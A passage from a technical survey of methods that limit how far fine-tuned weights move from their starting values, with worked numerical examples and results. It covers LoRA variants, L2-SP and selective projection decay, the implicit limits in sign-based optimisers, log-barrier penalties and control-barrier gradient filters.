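NB-LoRA's main benefit was that it worked across a wider range of learning rates. LoRA's best score at rank 16 was slightly higher than NB-LoRA's. Across three other base models and both mathematics and coding, the best scores averaged 52.3% for NB-LoRA and 51.6% for LoRA. On the much larger LLaMA-3-70B, NB-LoRA scored 87.1%, 85.4% and 83.3% as the learning rate rose from 0.00005 to 0.0005, while LoRA scored 86.2% at the two lower rates and failed at the highest. NB-LoRA took about 9% longer to train and used about 6% more memory.

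Part of this advantage may come from how training starts rather than from the limit. LoRA starts with B at zero and A small, so its first gradients are small. For example, suppose each matrix were a single number, with δ = ba, b = 0 and a = 0.1. If the loss's slope is −3 for δ, it is only −0.3 for b and 0 for a. NB-LoRA also starts with B at zero, but the Cayley transformation then gives every row of A a length of 1.

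The effect on forgetting was larger. The team adapted a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to recognise house numbers. LoRA learned the new task, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80% to below 10%. NB-LoRA, with the nuclear norm of its update limited to a tenth of that of the starting weights, learned the new task about as well and kept high ImageNet accuracy throughout. Stopping LoRA early would not have avoided the trade-off, because its ImageNet accuracy collapsed before it had finished learning the house numbers. The default learning rate in this test was 0.005, five times the rate at which LoRA had failed on the language model at rank 128, so an unusually high learning rate may explain some of the collapse.

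Sawada and Goyal tested NB-LoRA independently. On their mixed training data, it reached a perplexity of 4.40, against 4.77 for LoRA, and its perplexity on wiki text was 15.7, against 19.6. When trained only on Hausa instructions, it forgot slightly less wiki text than LoRA but fitted the training data slightly worse (23.9 against 22.6). They found the method "a little unstable" and the Cayley form sometimes hard to optimise.

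They also point out that NB-LoRA spreads the update over more directions than LoRA does, and their experiments can't separate the benefit of spreading from the benefit of a smaller norm. In *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that updates dominated by a few singular values are more likely to disrupt old knowledge. Their method sets the update's overall magnitude separately and balances its components.

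### A limit taken from the starting weights

The same numerical limit can be tight for one layer and loose for another. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) therefore derives each layer's limit from that layer's starting weights. Its method, SCLoRA, writes the update as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains k trainable singular values and U and V contain the corresponding directions. Between gradient steps, it clips each value in Σ to a range from 0 to a chosen quantile of the starting matrix's singular values. SCLoRA counts the quantile down from the largest value, so 0.5 sets the maximum at the median and a higher setting gives a tighter limit.

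The numbers in Σ are the update's true singular values only if the columns of U are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the same holds for V. SCLoRA encourages this with a penalty but does not guarantee it. If the same two columns coincided in both U and V, and each had a value of 1 in Σ, the update would stretch that direction by a factor of 2. In the run that Wi and Park examined, the orthogonality error fell below 0.01 early in training, so the limit held approximately.

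Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases and to classify film reviews, and LLaMA-2-7B to answer commonsense questions. They then measured how well each model still handled text from books.

| Task | Task accuracy, LoRA / SCLoRA | Book text, before / LoRA / SCLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 89.1% / 90.3% | 61.6% / 3.8% / 32.0% accuracy |
| Film reviews | 94.8% / 95.4% | 61.6% / 32.4% / 51.3% accuracy |
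| Commonsense | 77.6% / 81.0% | 6.61 / 11.36 / 8.29 perplexity |

SCLoRA learned more and forgot less in all three cases, but clipping accounts for only part of the difference. A version with the same UΣVᵀ form and penalty but no clipping kept 17.6% accuracy on book text after the paraphrase task and 49.7% after the film reviews. Clipping added less than two points to the second figure. Results were stable for quantiles of 0.3 and above, while a looser setting of 0.1 led to more forgetting.

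The theory behind SCLoRA is weaker than these results. Wi and Park approximate how much the update lowers the weights' log-probability given the pretraining data, and claim that the drop is at least c‖ΔW‖, where c is the lowest sensitivity in any direction. But their approximation gives a minimum of ½c‖ΔW‖², which is smaller whenever ‖ΔW‖ is below 2. With c = 1 and ‖ΔW‖ = 0.5, the drop can be 0.125, below the claimed minimum of 0.5. The corrected minimum is also zero if the weights can move in some direction without affecting the outputs.

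### Learning near the limit

Reparameterisation can make learning very slow near the limit. With δ = tanh(u), the loss in the one-parameter example has the slope

dL/du = (δ − 3)(1 − δ²)

The first factor is the ordinary slope. The second is the slope of tanh, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the limit, so changes in u have less and less effect on δ. The single-weight version of NB-LoRA behaves differently. Up to a sign, and with a limit of 1, it is

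δ = 4v(1 − v²)/(1 + v²)²

The table compares both with projection. NB-LoRA uses a learning rate of 0.05 because its slope is much steeper at the start, and the other two use 0.5.

| Step | Projection | tanh | NB-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With tanh, the gap between δ and its limit after t steps is roughly 1/(4t), so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps. Moving away from the limit is also slow. Suppose the loss changes to ½δ² after step 100, making 0 the best update. The next step moves δ by only about 0.00001, and it takes more than 200 steps to bring δ below 0.5. An optimiser such as Adam would offset some of this slowdown, because it enlarges steps when recent gradients have been small.

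NB-LoRA's slope also falls to zero at the limit, but δ reaches the limit at a finite v, about 0.414, and decreases beyond it. The loss therefore has an ordinary minimum there, which gradient descent approaches quickly. In the table, the first step overshoots to v = 0.6, where δ is only 0.830, and the second step corrects this. If the best update later becomes 0, any small displacement from v ≈ 0.414 grows by more than half at each step, so δ soon leaves the limit.

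DeLoRA with a fixed λ has a similar zero slope when all its terms point in the best available direction. Its normalisation also slows learning. Changing the length of bᵢ or aᵢ does not affect the update, so gradient steps lengthen these vectors, as *AdamP* proved for weights of this kind, and a longer vector turns less at each step. SCLoRA does not saturate, because it clips the stored singular values by projection, which leaves their gradients unchanged. Ordinary LoRA does not saturate either, because it has no limit.

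Saturation can also help. Wang and colleagues credit it for NB-LoRA's stability at a high learning rate over a full pass through the mathematics data. In Bini and colleagues' image experiments, a layer trained with DeLoRA moved quickly away from its starting weights and then stopped, while the same layer trained with LoRA kept moving after image quality had begun to decline.

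## Fixed penalties on distance

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended a fixed penalty on squared distance as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. They called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". With λ/2 in place of the earlier coefficient c, training minimises

L(θ0 + δ) + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖ is the Frobenius norm. A new output layer has no pretrained weights to return to, so Li and colleagues pulled that layer towards zero instead, with a separate coefficient.

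In the one-parameter example, the penalised loss is ½(δ − 3)² + (λ/2)δ². Its slope is δ − 3 + λδ, which is zero at

δ = 3/(1 + λ)

With λ = 2, training ends at δ = 1, as it would with a hard limit of 1. If different training data move the best update from 3 to 6, the same coefficient gives δ = 2, while the hard limit still gives 1.

| Restriction | Final δ, best update 3 | Final δ, best update 6 |
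|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| λ = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| λ = 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard limit of 1 | 1 | 1 |

A stronger task signal therefore moves the parameters further, and so does scaling up the loss. If a developer sums the loss over ten examples instead of averaging it, the task loss becomes ten times as large, and λ = 2 gives δ = 2.5 instead of 1. Neither change affects how far a hard limit lets the parameters move.

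The penalty implies a limit on distance if the task loss cannot fall below zero and training ends with a penalised loss no higher than the starting loss. The distance is then at most √(2L(θ0)/λ), but this limit is loose and depends on the task. The example starts with a loss of 4.5, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 1 this way requires λ = 9, and training then stops at δ = 0.3.

The weights can also move further during training than their final distance. At a learning rate of 0.5 with λ = 2, δ goes from 0 to 1.5, then 0.75, then 1.125, and gradually settles at 1. A larger λ makes this worse because it adds to the curvature. At λ = 3, δ alternates between 0 and 1.5 forever, so the developer has to reduce the learning rate.

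### What the penalty preserves

With several parameters, the penalty restricts movement in some directions more than others. Li and colleagues showed that if the loss is quadratic with curvature h in some direction, the weights travel a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the task optimum in that direction. In the two-parameter example, the curvatures are 1 and 10, so λ = 2 allows a third of the movement in a but five-sixths in b. Training ends at (1, 0.83), a distance of 1.30. The same coefficient gave a distance of 1 in the first example, but here that distance requires λ ≈ 3.48, which leads to (0.67, 0.74), the same point that projection found.

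A penalty on the norm itself, λ|δ| instead of (λ/2)δ², pulls with the same strength at every distance. In the one-parameter example, λ = 2 again gives δ = 1, but when the best update moves to 6 it gives δ = 4. With λ at 3 or above, δ stays at zero in the original example. Penalties of this kind can keep individual weights at their starting values. Li and colleagues tested two of them and got rather poor results, partly because stochastic gradient descent works poorly with the abrupt change of slope at the starting point.

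"Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks" fine-tuned ResNet image classifiers in its main experiments and compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and was the usual choice at the time. It measured forgetting by reattaching the original output layer and testing the fine-tuned model on its original task.

| New task | New-task accuracy, decay to zero / L2-SP | Points lost on original task, decay to zero / L2-SP |
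|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% / 84.2% | 24.1 / 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% / 85.1% | 14.1 / 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% / 83.5% | 15.4 / 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% / 86.4% | 16.9 / 3.6 |

L2-SP learned the new tasks better than ordinary weight decay and forgot much less, while adding less than 1% to the computation per step. However, L2-SP both adds a pull towards the starting weights and removes the pull towards zero, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Some of the forgetting under ordinary decay probably came from the decay itself. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that decay towards zero sped up the loss of internal representations, while a pull towards the starting weights delayed or prevented it. The pull did not stop fine-tuning from suppressing behaviour, because suppression required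 only a small move away from the starting weights, which the task gradient maintained despite the penalty.

Li and colleagues also tried weighting the penalty by Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the original model's outputs are to each parameter. This reduced the loss on the original task by another 0.4 to 0.6 points and made no clear difference on the new task. They recommended the simpler penalty.

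### Selective projection decay

L2-SP pulls every layer toward its pretrained weights at every step. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that a large coefficient therefore stops the model from fitting the new data, while a small one barely restrains it. Their method, selective projection decay (SPD), determines separately for each layer at each step whether to apply the pull.

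Let δ be a layer's update before a step, g its current gradient, and δ̂ its provisional update after the step. SPD checks the sign of g · δ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A negative value means that moving further in the layer's overall direction of travel would reduce the loss, so SPD leaves the layer alone. A positive value means that it would increase the loss, and SPD then sets

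δ ← (1 − λr) δ̂, with r = max(0, ‖δ̂‖ − ‖δ‖)/‖δ̂‖

If λ is 1, this projects the layer back to its previous distance whenever the step would have increased it. A smaller λ allows some growth, and a larger one moves the layer closer to its pretrained weights. λ is therefore easier to interpret than the coefficient in L2-SP, whose effect depends on the scale of the loss.

SPD restrains momentum but does not limit distance. In the one-parameter example, the loss keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 3, so SPD never pulls δ back on the way, and training ends at 3. With the same momentum rule as in the projection example and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training overshoots to δ = 4.81 before coming back. With SPD at λ = 1, δ gets no further than 3.09.

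Tian, Huang and Kira compared the two penalties by fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on clip art. They tested it on new clip art and on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick line drawings.

| Method and coefficient | Distance moved | Clip art | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
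| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| SPD, 0.5 | 0.48 | 79.9% | 41.8% |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 45.7% |

Across the SPD runs, models that moved less were more accurate on other kinds of image (a correlation of −0.96 between distance and accuracy), and Tian, Huang and Kira take this as support for staying close to the starting weights. But at a distance of 0.34, the L2-SP model was no better on other images than the unrestricted one, while the SPD model was four points better. Which layers moved, and when, seems to have mattered more than the total distance.

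SPD also relies on the starting model being good for the task. CLIP recognises quick line drawings poorly. After fine-tuning on them, it scored 66.8% on new ones with SPD and 68.7% with ordinary training, although SPD did much better on every other kind of image. SPD can be combined with LoRA by pulling the two trained matrices towards zero, which avoids storing a second copy of the starting weights. With LLaMA-7B, this raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 74.7% to 77.8%.

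### When some coefficient matches the limit

In every example so far, some coefficient reproduces the hard limit. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the task loss and the restricted quantity are both convex, meaning that their graphs never rise above the straight line segment joining any two of their points. The coefficient must balance the slope of the loss at the limit. In the example, the loss has slope −2 at δ = 1 and the penalty has slope λ, so λ must be 2. When the best update is 6, the loss has slope −5 at the limit, so λ must be 5. The developer can learn this slope only by finding the best permitted weights, after which the penalty is no longer needed.

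Neural networks do not have convex losses, and without convexity there may be no suitable coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with one variable, x, between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

where ε is between 0 and 1. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted x is the largest one, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, where cos x is 0.866. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. The table gives its value at the two ends and at the correct answer.

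| c | x = 0 | x = π/6 | x = π/2 | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.116 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.155 | 0.577 | π/2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.316 | 0.9 | π/2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.416 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.866 | 2 | 0 |

When c is below 1, the penalised answer is π/2, which breaks the limit as badly as possible. When c is above 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the limit but makes no progress on the task. The two answers are equally good when c is exactly 1, so no coefficient gives π/6. A coefficient of 0.577 balances the slopes at π/6, but that point is then the highest on the penalised curve, so gradient descent moves away from it.

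The reason is the shape of the trade-off between the two quantities. Plot sin x horizontally and cos x vertically, and the available combinations form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. All combinations with the same value of cos x + c sin x lie on a straight line with slope −c. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it is about to lose contact with the curve. On a curve that bulges outward, the last point of contact is always an end. If the curve sagged towards the origin, the line could rest on its middle, and changing c would move the point of contact smoothly along it. A hard limit works on either shape, because it picks out a point by its horizontal position. (A Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts, with suitable damping, also finds arcsin ε.)

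The form of the penalty affects this shape. The rule sin x ≤ ε permits the same values as x ≤ arcsin ε, so a developer could penalise x² instead. The penalised loss cos x + (λ/2)x² has its minimum at π/6 when λ is about 0.955, and varying λ between 0.637 and 1 moves the minimum through every intermediate point. The cosine example therefore does not show that L2-SP would fail on this loss.

With other losses, however, L2-SP may be unable to match a hard limit at any λ. Suppose δ lies between 0 and 3 and the task loss is 4.5 − δ⁴/18, which falls slowly near the starting weights and faster further out. A hard limit of 1 gives δ = 1, with a loss of 4.44. With L2-SP, every λ below 1 gives δ = 3 and every λ above 1 gives δ = 0. Fine-tuning could produce a loss like this if a model has to move some distance before a new skill begins to work. Nobody can tell in advance whether a real network's trade-off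 curve has this shape near the chosen limit, because plotting the curve there requires solving the constrained problem.

### Finding a coefficient

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, the developer has to search for it. Ramirez and colleagues measured the effort on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, requiring that at most half of its weights be active. They penalised the fraction of active weights. They started with one coefficient that was clearly too small and one that was clearly too large, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

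| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven complete training runs to come within one percentage point of the limit, and the final model is still slightly over it. The sixth run had already met the limit, but by more than a percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues object to such overshooting because it can reduce performance, but training accuracy here was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of lost performance. It used a simple classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 19 positive coefficients from 0.0001 to 100, and none came within a percentage point of that target. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability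 of 54% with an accuracy of 99.5%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. An automatically adjusted multiplier reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable coefficient.

A search by repeated halving relies on the distance changing smoothly with the coefficient. With the loss 4.5 − δ⁴/18, the search would converge to λ = 1 while the distance kept jumping between 0 and 3. A coefficient found for one task also may not suit the next, as the change from λ = 2 to λ = 3.48 showed. A radius sets the same limit on distance for every task, although the best radius may differ.

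### Accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it hard to see when a requirement has been relaxed. A hard limit specifies the required level, so anyone can check whether the model meets it, and relaxing it visibly changes the specification. Lowering a penalty's coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but looks like routine tuning. In the one-parameter example, changing λ from 2 to 0.5 doubles the distance from 1 to 2, which can't be seen from the new value of λ alone. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is supposed to have no gap in its treatment of different groups. Its developers could accept a small gap to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

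Ramirez and colleagues also discuss several defenses of penalties. Some aims are preferences rather than requirements, and a developer who wants a model to stay fairly close to its starting weights may accept more distance in exchange for better performance. The threshold may also be arbitrary. If nothing important changes between a distance of 0.99 and 1.01, a hard limit of 1 treats the two differently without good reason. Penalties are also familiar and often work well enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept these defenses for preferences and for proxy quantities without a clear threshold, but not for requirements.

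A limit on distance can be a means to another goal or a requirement in itself. Li and colleagues restricted distance to improve accuracy, so a penalty suited their purpose, and they could choose its coefficient by validation accuracy. For a company that promises a customer or a regulator that no layer will move by more than 1%, the limit is a requirement. The company could still train with a penalty if it stated the limit, measured the final distance and rejected any model that exceeded it. Distance is unusually easy to audit because the distance between two sets of weights doesn't depend on the data the model receives, whereas a model that meets a fairness requirement on its training data may fail it on new data.

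### Decay that acts as a hard limit

Developers often apply a pull towards the starting weights separately from the gradient step, which is called decoupled decay. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that with plain gradient descent, this is exactly equivalent to training on the penalised loss. But if the optimiser ignores the size of the gradient, the pull becomes a hard limit on how far the weights can move.

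Consider an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Every weight moves by η in the direction that reduces the loss, and decay then pulls it back in proportion to its distance from the start:

δ ← δ − ηs − ηλδ, where s is 1, 0 or −1

The new size of any entry is therefore at most (1 − ηλ)|δ| + η, as long as ηλ is no greater than 1. If |δ| is at most 1/λ before the step, this is at most

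(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

Every entry of δ is zero when fine-tuning starts. The task loss can push an entry with a strength of at most 1, however steep the loss is, and the penalty's pull back toward zero reaches that strength at a distance of 1/λ. The penalty therefore sets a hard limit of 1/λ on the largest absolute entry, which holds at every step for any loss.

With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, δ in the one-parameter example moves through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. It follows the same path if the best update is 6 instead of 3, whereas plain gradient descent with λ = 1 would end at 3 instead of 1.5. The rule also resembles a hard limit when the best update is well inside the limit. With λ = 0.25 the limit is 4, and δ approaches 3 and then oscillates around it by up to about a step. L2-SP with the same coefficient would stop at 2.4.

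Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved a fuller result for Lion, a sign-based optimiser with momentum, under ordinary decay towards zero. Weights that start outside the limit of 1/λ approach it exponentially fast, and once inside they stay there while Lion minimises the loss within the limit. When the team trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. On a test loss with its minimum at a distance of 1.5, the final loss began to rise only when λ reached about 0.6, close to the value of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 at which the limit starts to exclude the minimum. An ordinary penalty would have raised the loss at any positive λ. The theory also applies to fine-tuning if the loss is treated as a function of δ, so that zero stands for the starting weights.

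Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps the directions of the momentum matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. For example, it turns a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2) into one with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), while taking the sign of each entry would give (1, 1) and (1, −1). Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decay limits the spectral norm to 1/λ. The first part of their argument works for any norm. If the norm of an optimiser's step never exceeds b before multiplication by η, decay limits the distance under that norm to b/λ. So plain gradient descent also gains a hard limit if the developer clips the task gradient to a maximum norm before adding the pull. However, an optimiser with bounded steps does not necessarily find the best weights inside the limit.

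*LionMuon* (2026) rewrites each step as a weighted average of the current weights and a point on the surface of the norm ball of radius 1/λ. Because the ball is convex, weights that start inside it stay inside it. LionMuon alternates between sign steps and spectral steps, so the limit on single entries holds throughout, but a sign step can take the weights outside the smaller spectral ball.

The guarantee is weaker for AdamW, which combines Adam with decoupled decay. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges when training on the full dataset at every step, the point it reaches satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum with every entry limited to 1/λ, but it does not prove that AdamW converges. Individual steps can also be larger than those of a sign-based optimiser. At common settings, a large gradient after a long run of tiny ones produces a step of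 about 3.2η, so entries can temporarily exceed 1/λ. SPD has no such guarantee, because the argument requires a pull at every step.

At ordinary settings, the hidden limit is usually too loose to matter in fine-tuning. A decay coefficient of 0.1 allows each weight to change by up to 10, but 10,000 sign-based steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move a weight by at most 0.1. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves more generally that if the learning rate times the decay coefficient is at most 1/(2K) over K steps, weights that start within half of the limit never pass three-quarters of it.

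A developer who wants the limit to be active can choose the radius first and calculate λ from it. To keep every weight within 0.001 of its starting value, λ must be 1,000, and at a learning rate of 0.00001 a weight pushed steadily in one direction covers 63% of that distance in 100 steps. The developers of Scion, a related optimiser, choose a radius for each layer, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) shows that this is the same as setting the layer's decay coefficient to 1 divided by the radius. Ramirez and colleagues' complaint about hidden relaxation is much weaker here, because with a sign-based optimiser, halving λ from 1,000 to 500 doubles the permitted change in each weight from 0.001 to 0.002, whatever the task.

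## Barrier penalties and gradient filters

A fixed penalty lets the weights move any distance if the task loss pulls hard enough. A barrier penalty is meant to rule this out. With the most common form, the logarithmic barrier, training minimises

L(θ0 + δ) − μ log(r² − ‖δ‖²)

where ‖δ‖ is the Frobenius norm, r is the radius and μ is a positive coefficient. As the distance approaches r, the quantity inside the logarithm approaches zero and the barrier term rises to infinity. The gradient of r² − ‖δ‖² is −2δ and the slope of log x is 1/x, so the gradient of the barrier term is

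2μδ / (r² − ‖δ‖²)

The gradient of L2-SP is λδ, so the barrier acts like L2-SP with a coefficient that starts at 2μ/r² and grows without bound as the weights approach the limit.

A barrier method has to start strictly inside the limit, because the logarithm is undefined elsewhere. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, give this as the reason standard barriers had not been used in deep convolutional networks. They wanted to restrict a network's outputs, and finding any weights that satisfy such restrictions is itself a hard training problem. A limit on distance avoids this difficulty, because fine-tuning starts at δ = 0, the centre of the ball.

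### Smaller steps near the limit

In the one-parameter example, the penalised loss is ½(δ − 3)² − μ log(1 − δ²). Training stops where the pull of the task equals the push of the barrier:

3 − δ = 2μδ / (1 − δ²)

| μ | Final δ | Task loss | Curvature there | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.74 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.01 | 405 | 0.005 |

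The hard limit gives δ = 1 and a loss of 2, so a smaller μ comes closer to the best permitted answer. Kervadec and colleagues restate the standard result that, for a convex problem with a single limit, the final task loss is at most μ above the best permitted loss. With a separate limit for each of 100 layers, it is at most 100μ above.

A smaller μ lets the weights settle closer to the limit but requires a smaller learning rate. Without the barrier, any learning rate below 2 was stable, but with μ = 0.1 it must stay below about 0.04. In general, if the task loss pushes the weights outward with slope s at the limit, they stop about μ/s short of it, where the curvature is about s²/μ. Dividing μ by ten therefore divides both the gap and the largest stable learning rate by about ten.

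The developer doesn't know s in advance. If the best update rises from 3 to 6, the barrier with μ = 0.1 keeps δ at 0.98, whereas L2-SP would let it double. But the largest stable learning rate falls from 0.04 to 0.008.

With many parameters, the curvature is high only in the outward direction. At the final point for μ = 0.1, the barrier would add about 44 to the curvature outward and only about 2 sideways. But both directions usually share one learning rate, so movement along the surface of the ball slows down too. The barrier also affects updates well within the limit. If the best update were 0.5, training with μ = 0.1 would stop at 0.40, while projection would reach 0.5.

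### Jumping over the barrier

The barrier is infinitely high at the limit, but gradient descent moves in discrete steps and can step over it. With μ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, δ moves through 0.30, 0.56, 0.79, 0.97 and 0.85, then reaches 1.004. At that point r² − ‖δ‖² is negative, so the logarithm is undefined. The gradient formula still produces a number, but its sign has flipped, so the barrier pushes outward instead of inward. The next step moves δ to about 3.5, and training settles at 3.07, slightly further out than it would with no limit.

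A developer can prevent this by measuring the distance after each step and shortening any step that leaves the ball.

The usual way to reach a small μ is to start with a larger one and lower it in stages, so that each stage starts close to its solution. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with a relaxed version of the barrier, because using a small value from the beginning made training unstable. The final curvature is still about s²/μ, so with plain gradient descent the learning rate must fall along with μ.

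*Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier on the outputs of a network that set 24 hourly electricity prices. Together, the prices had to stay inside a norm ball. In a simulation using 90 days of Denver weather, both the barrier and a projection layer gave volatile results, and on some days peak demand was higher than under a flat price. The team attributes the barrier's volatility to numerical instability near the boundary, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The team's own method, which did best, averages prices that already lie inside the ball, so its output always stays inside too.

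### Continuing the barrier as a straight line

Kervadec and colleagues removed the undefined region by replacing the last part of the logarithm with a straight line. Let z = ‖δ‖² − r², which is negative inside the limit, and let t = 1/μ. Their log-barrier extension is

−(1/t) log(−z) if z ≤ −1/t²

tz + (1 + 2 log t)/t otherwise

The logarithmic part has slope −1/(tz), which reaches t at z = −1/t². From there the penalty continues as a straight line with slope t, so training can start anywhere and recover from a step that goes past the limit.

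Beyond the limit, the extension acts as a soft penalty. When the restricted quantity is squared distance, the straight part equals t‖δ‖² plus a constant, which is L2-SP with λ = 2t. In the one-parameter example with t = 10, δ stays within the limit of 1 as long as the best update is at most 21. A best update of 30 would give δ = 30/21, or about 1.43.

The extension also doesn't solve the problem of step size. In the run where δ escaped to 3.5, the extension would instead have sent δ from 1.004 back to −0.80, and it would then have kept bouncing around inside or near the limit until the developer reduced the learning rate.

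The experiments in "Constrained Deep Networks" are now mainly of historical interest. Kervadec and colleagues trained networks to outline objects in images without full labels, using restrictions on the size and position of each outline. They started t at 5 and raised it by 10% after every pass through the data, so it would reach about 590 after 50 passes. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct outline. On artificial images of two circles, the extension scored 0.945, the best competing method 0.798, and training with full labels 0.998. On prostate scans labeled only with a bounding box for each object, the extension scored 0.813, while a quadratic penalty and two methods with adjustable multipliers all scored zero.

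Much of that advantage came from balancing many conflicting restrictions. When the scans had a few labelled dots and the only restriction was on size, the extension scored 0.823, just ahead of the best multiplier method at 0.790. A limit on distance usually involves one restriction per layer, and δ = 0 satisfies all of them at once, so these results give little evidence of how the extension would compare with projection in fine-tuning.

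### Filtering the gradient

A barrier changes the loss throughout the ball, while a gradient filter leaves the loss unchanged and alters only the training steps that would approach the limit too fast. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) used such a filter to fine-tune language models in *Beyond Average Safety*.

Write the limit as g(θ) ≤ 0, and let each step be θ ← θ + ηd. Ordinary gradient descent uses d = −∇L. The filter chooses the direction closest to this one that satisfies

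∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ is a positive number. The left side is the rate at which g rises. Deep inside the limit, g is well below zero and the condition allows a fast rise. At the limit g is zero, so d cannot point outward. Outside it, d has to lead back in.

If the ordinary direction satisfies the condition, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the closest permitted direction differs from it only along ∇g, since any other change would add length without helping to meet the condition. So d = −∇L − λ∇g for some positive λ, and the condition holds with equality:

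−∇g · ∇L − λ‖∇g‖² = −κg

Solving for λ gives

λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²

When this formula gives a negative number, the ordinary direction is already acceptable and the filter sets λ to zero. λ acts as a penalty coefficient, but the filter recalculates it at every step, so the developer doesn't have to tune it.

The developer does have to choose κ, which Entesari and Fazlyab set to 1/η. Multiplying the condition by η then gives g + ∇g · (ηd) ≤ 0, so a step may use all the remaining room inside the limit, as estimated from the current slope of g.

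The condition comes from control theory, which uses it to keep machines within safe states. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, studied parameters that move continuously instead of in steps. Under mild conditions on the limit, parameters that start inside it stay inside, and those that start slightly outside approach it. The task loss never rises along a path inside the limit. As κ grows, the path approaches that of projected gradient descent with tiny steps. *On Constraints in First-Order Optimization* (2021) also restricts velocity instead of position, but analyses large discrete steps, which matter more for training neural networks.

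### A filter on distance

To limit distance, take g = ‖δ‖² − r², so that ∇g = 2δ. The filter then caps the outward part of d at

κ(r² − ‖δ‖²) / (2‖δ‖)

and leaves the sideways part unchanged. The table shows the one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Projection | Filter, κ = 10 | Filter, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
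| 4 | 1.000 | 1.022 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

The first three steps are the same as in unrestricted training. With κ = 1/η = 10, the fourth step goes slightly past the limit because squared distance curves upward, so its slope underestimates the increase. Halving κ keeps δ inside the limit, but each later step covers only about half of the remaining gap.

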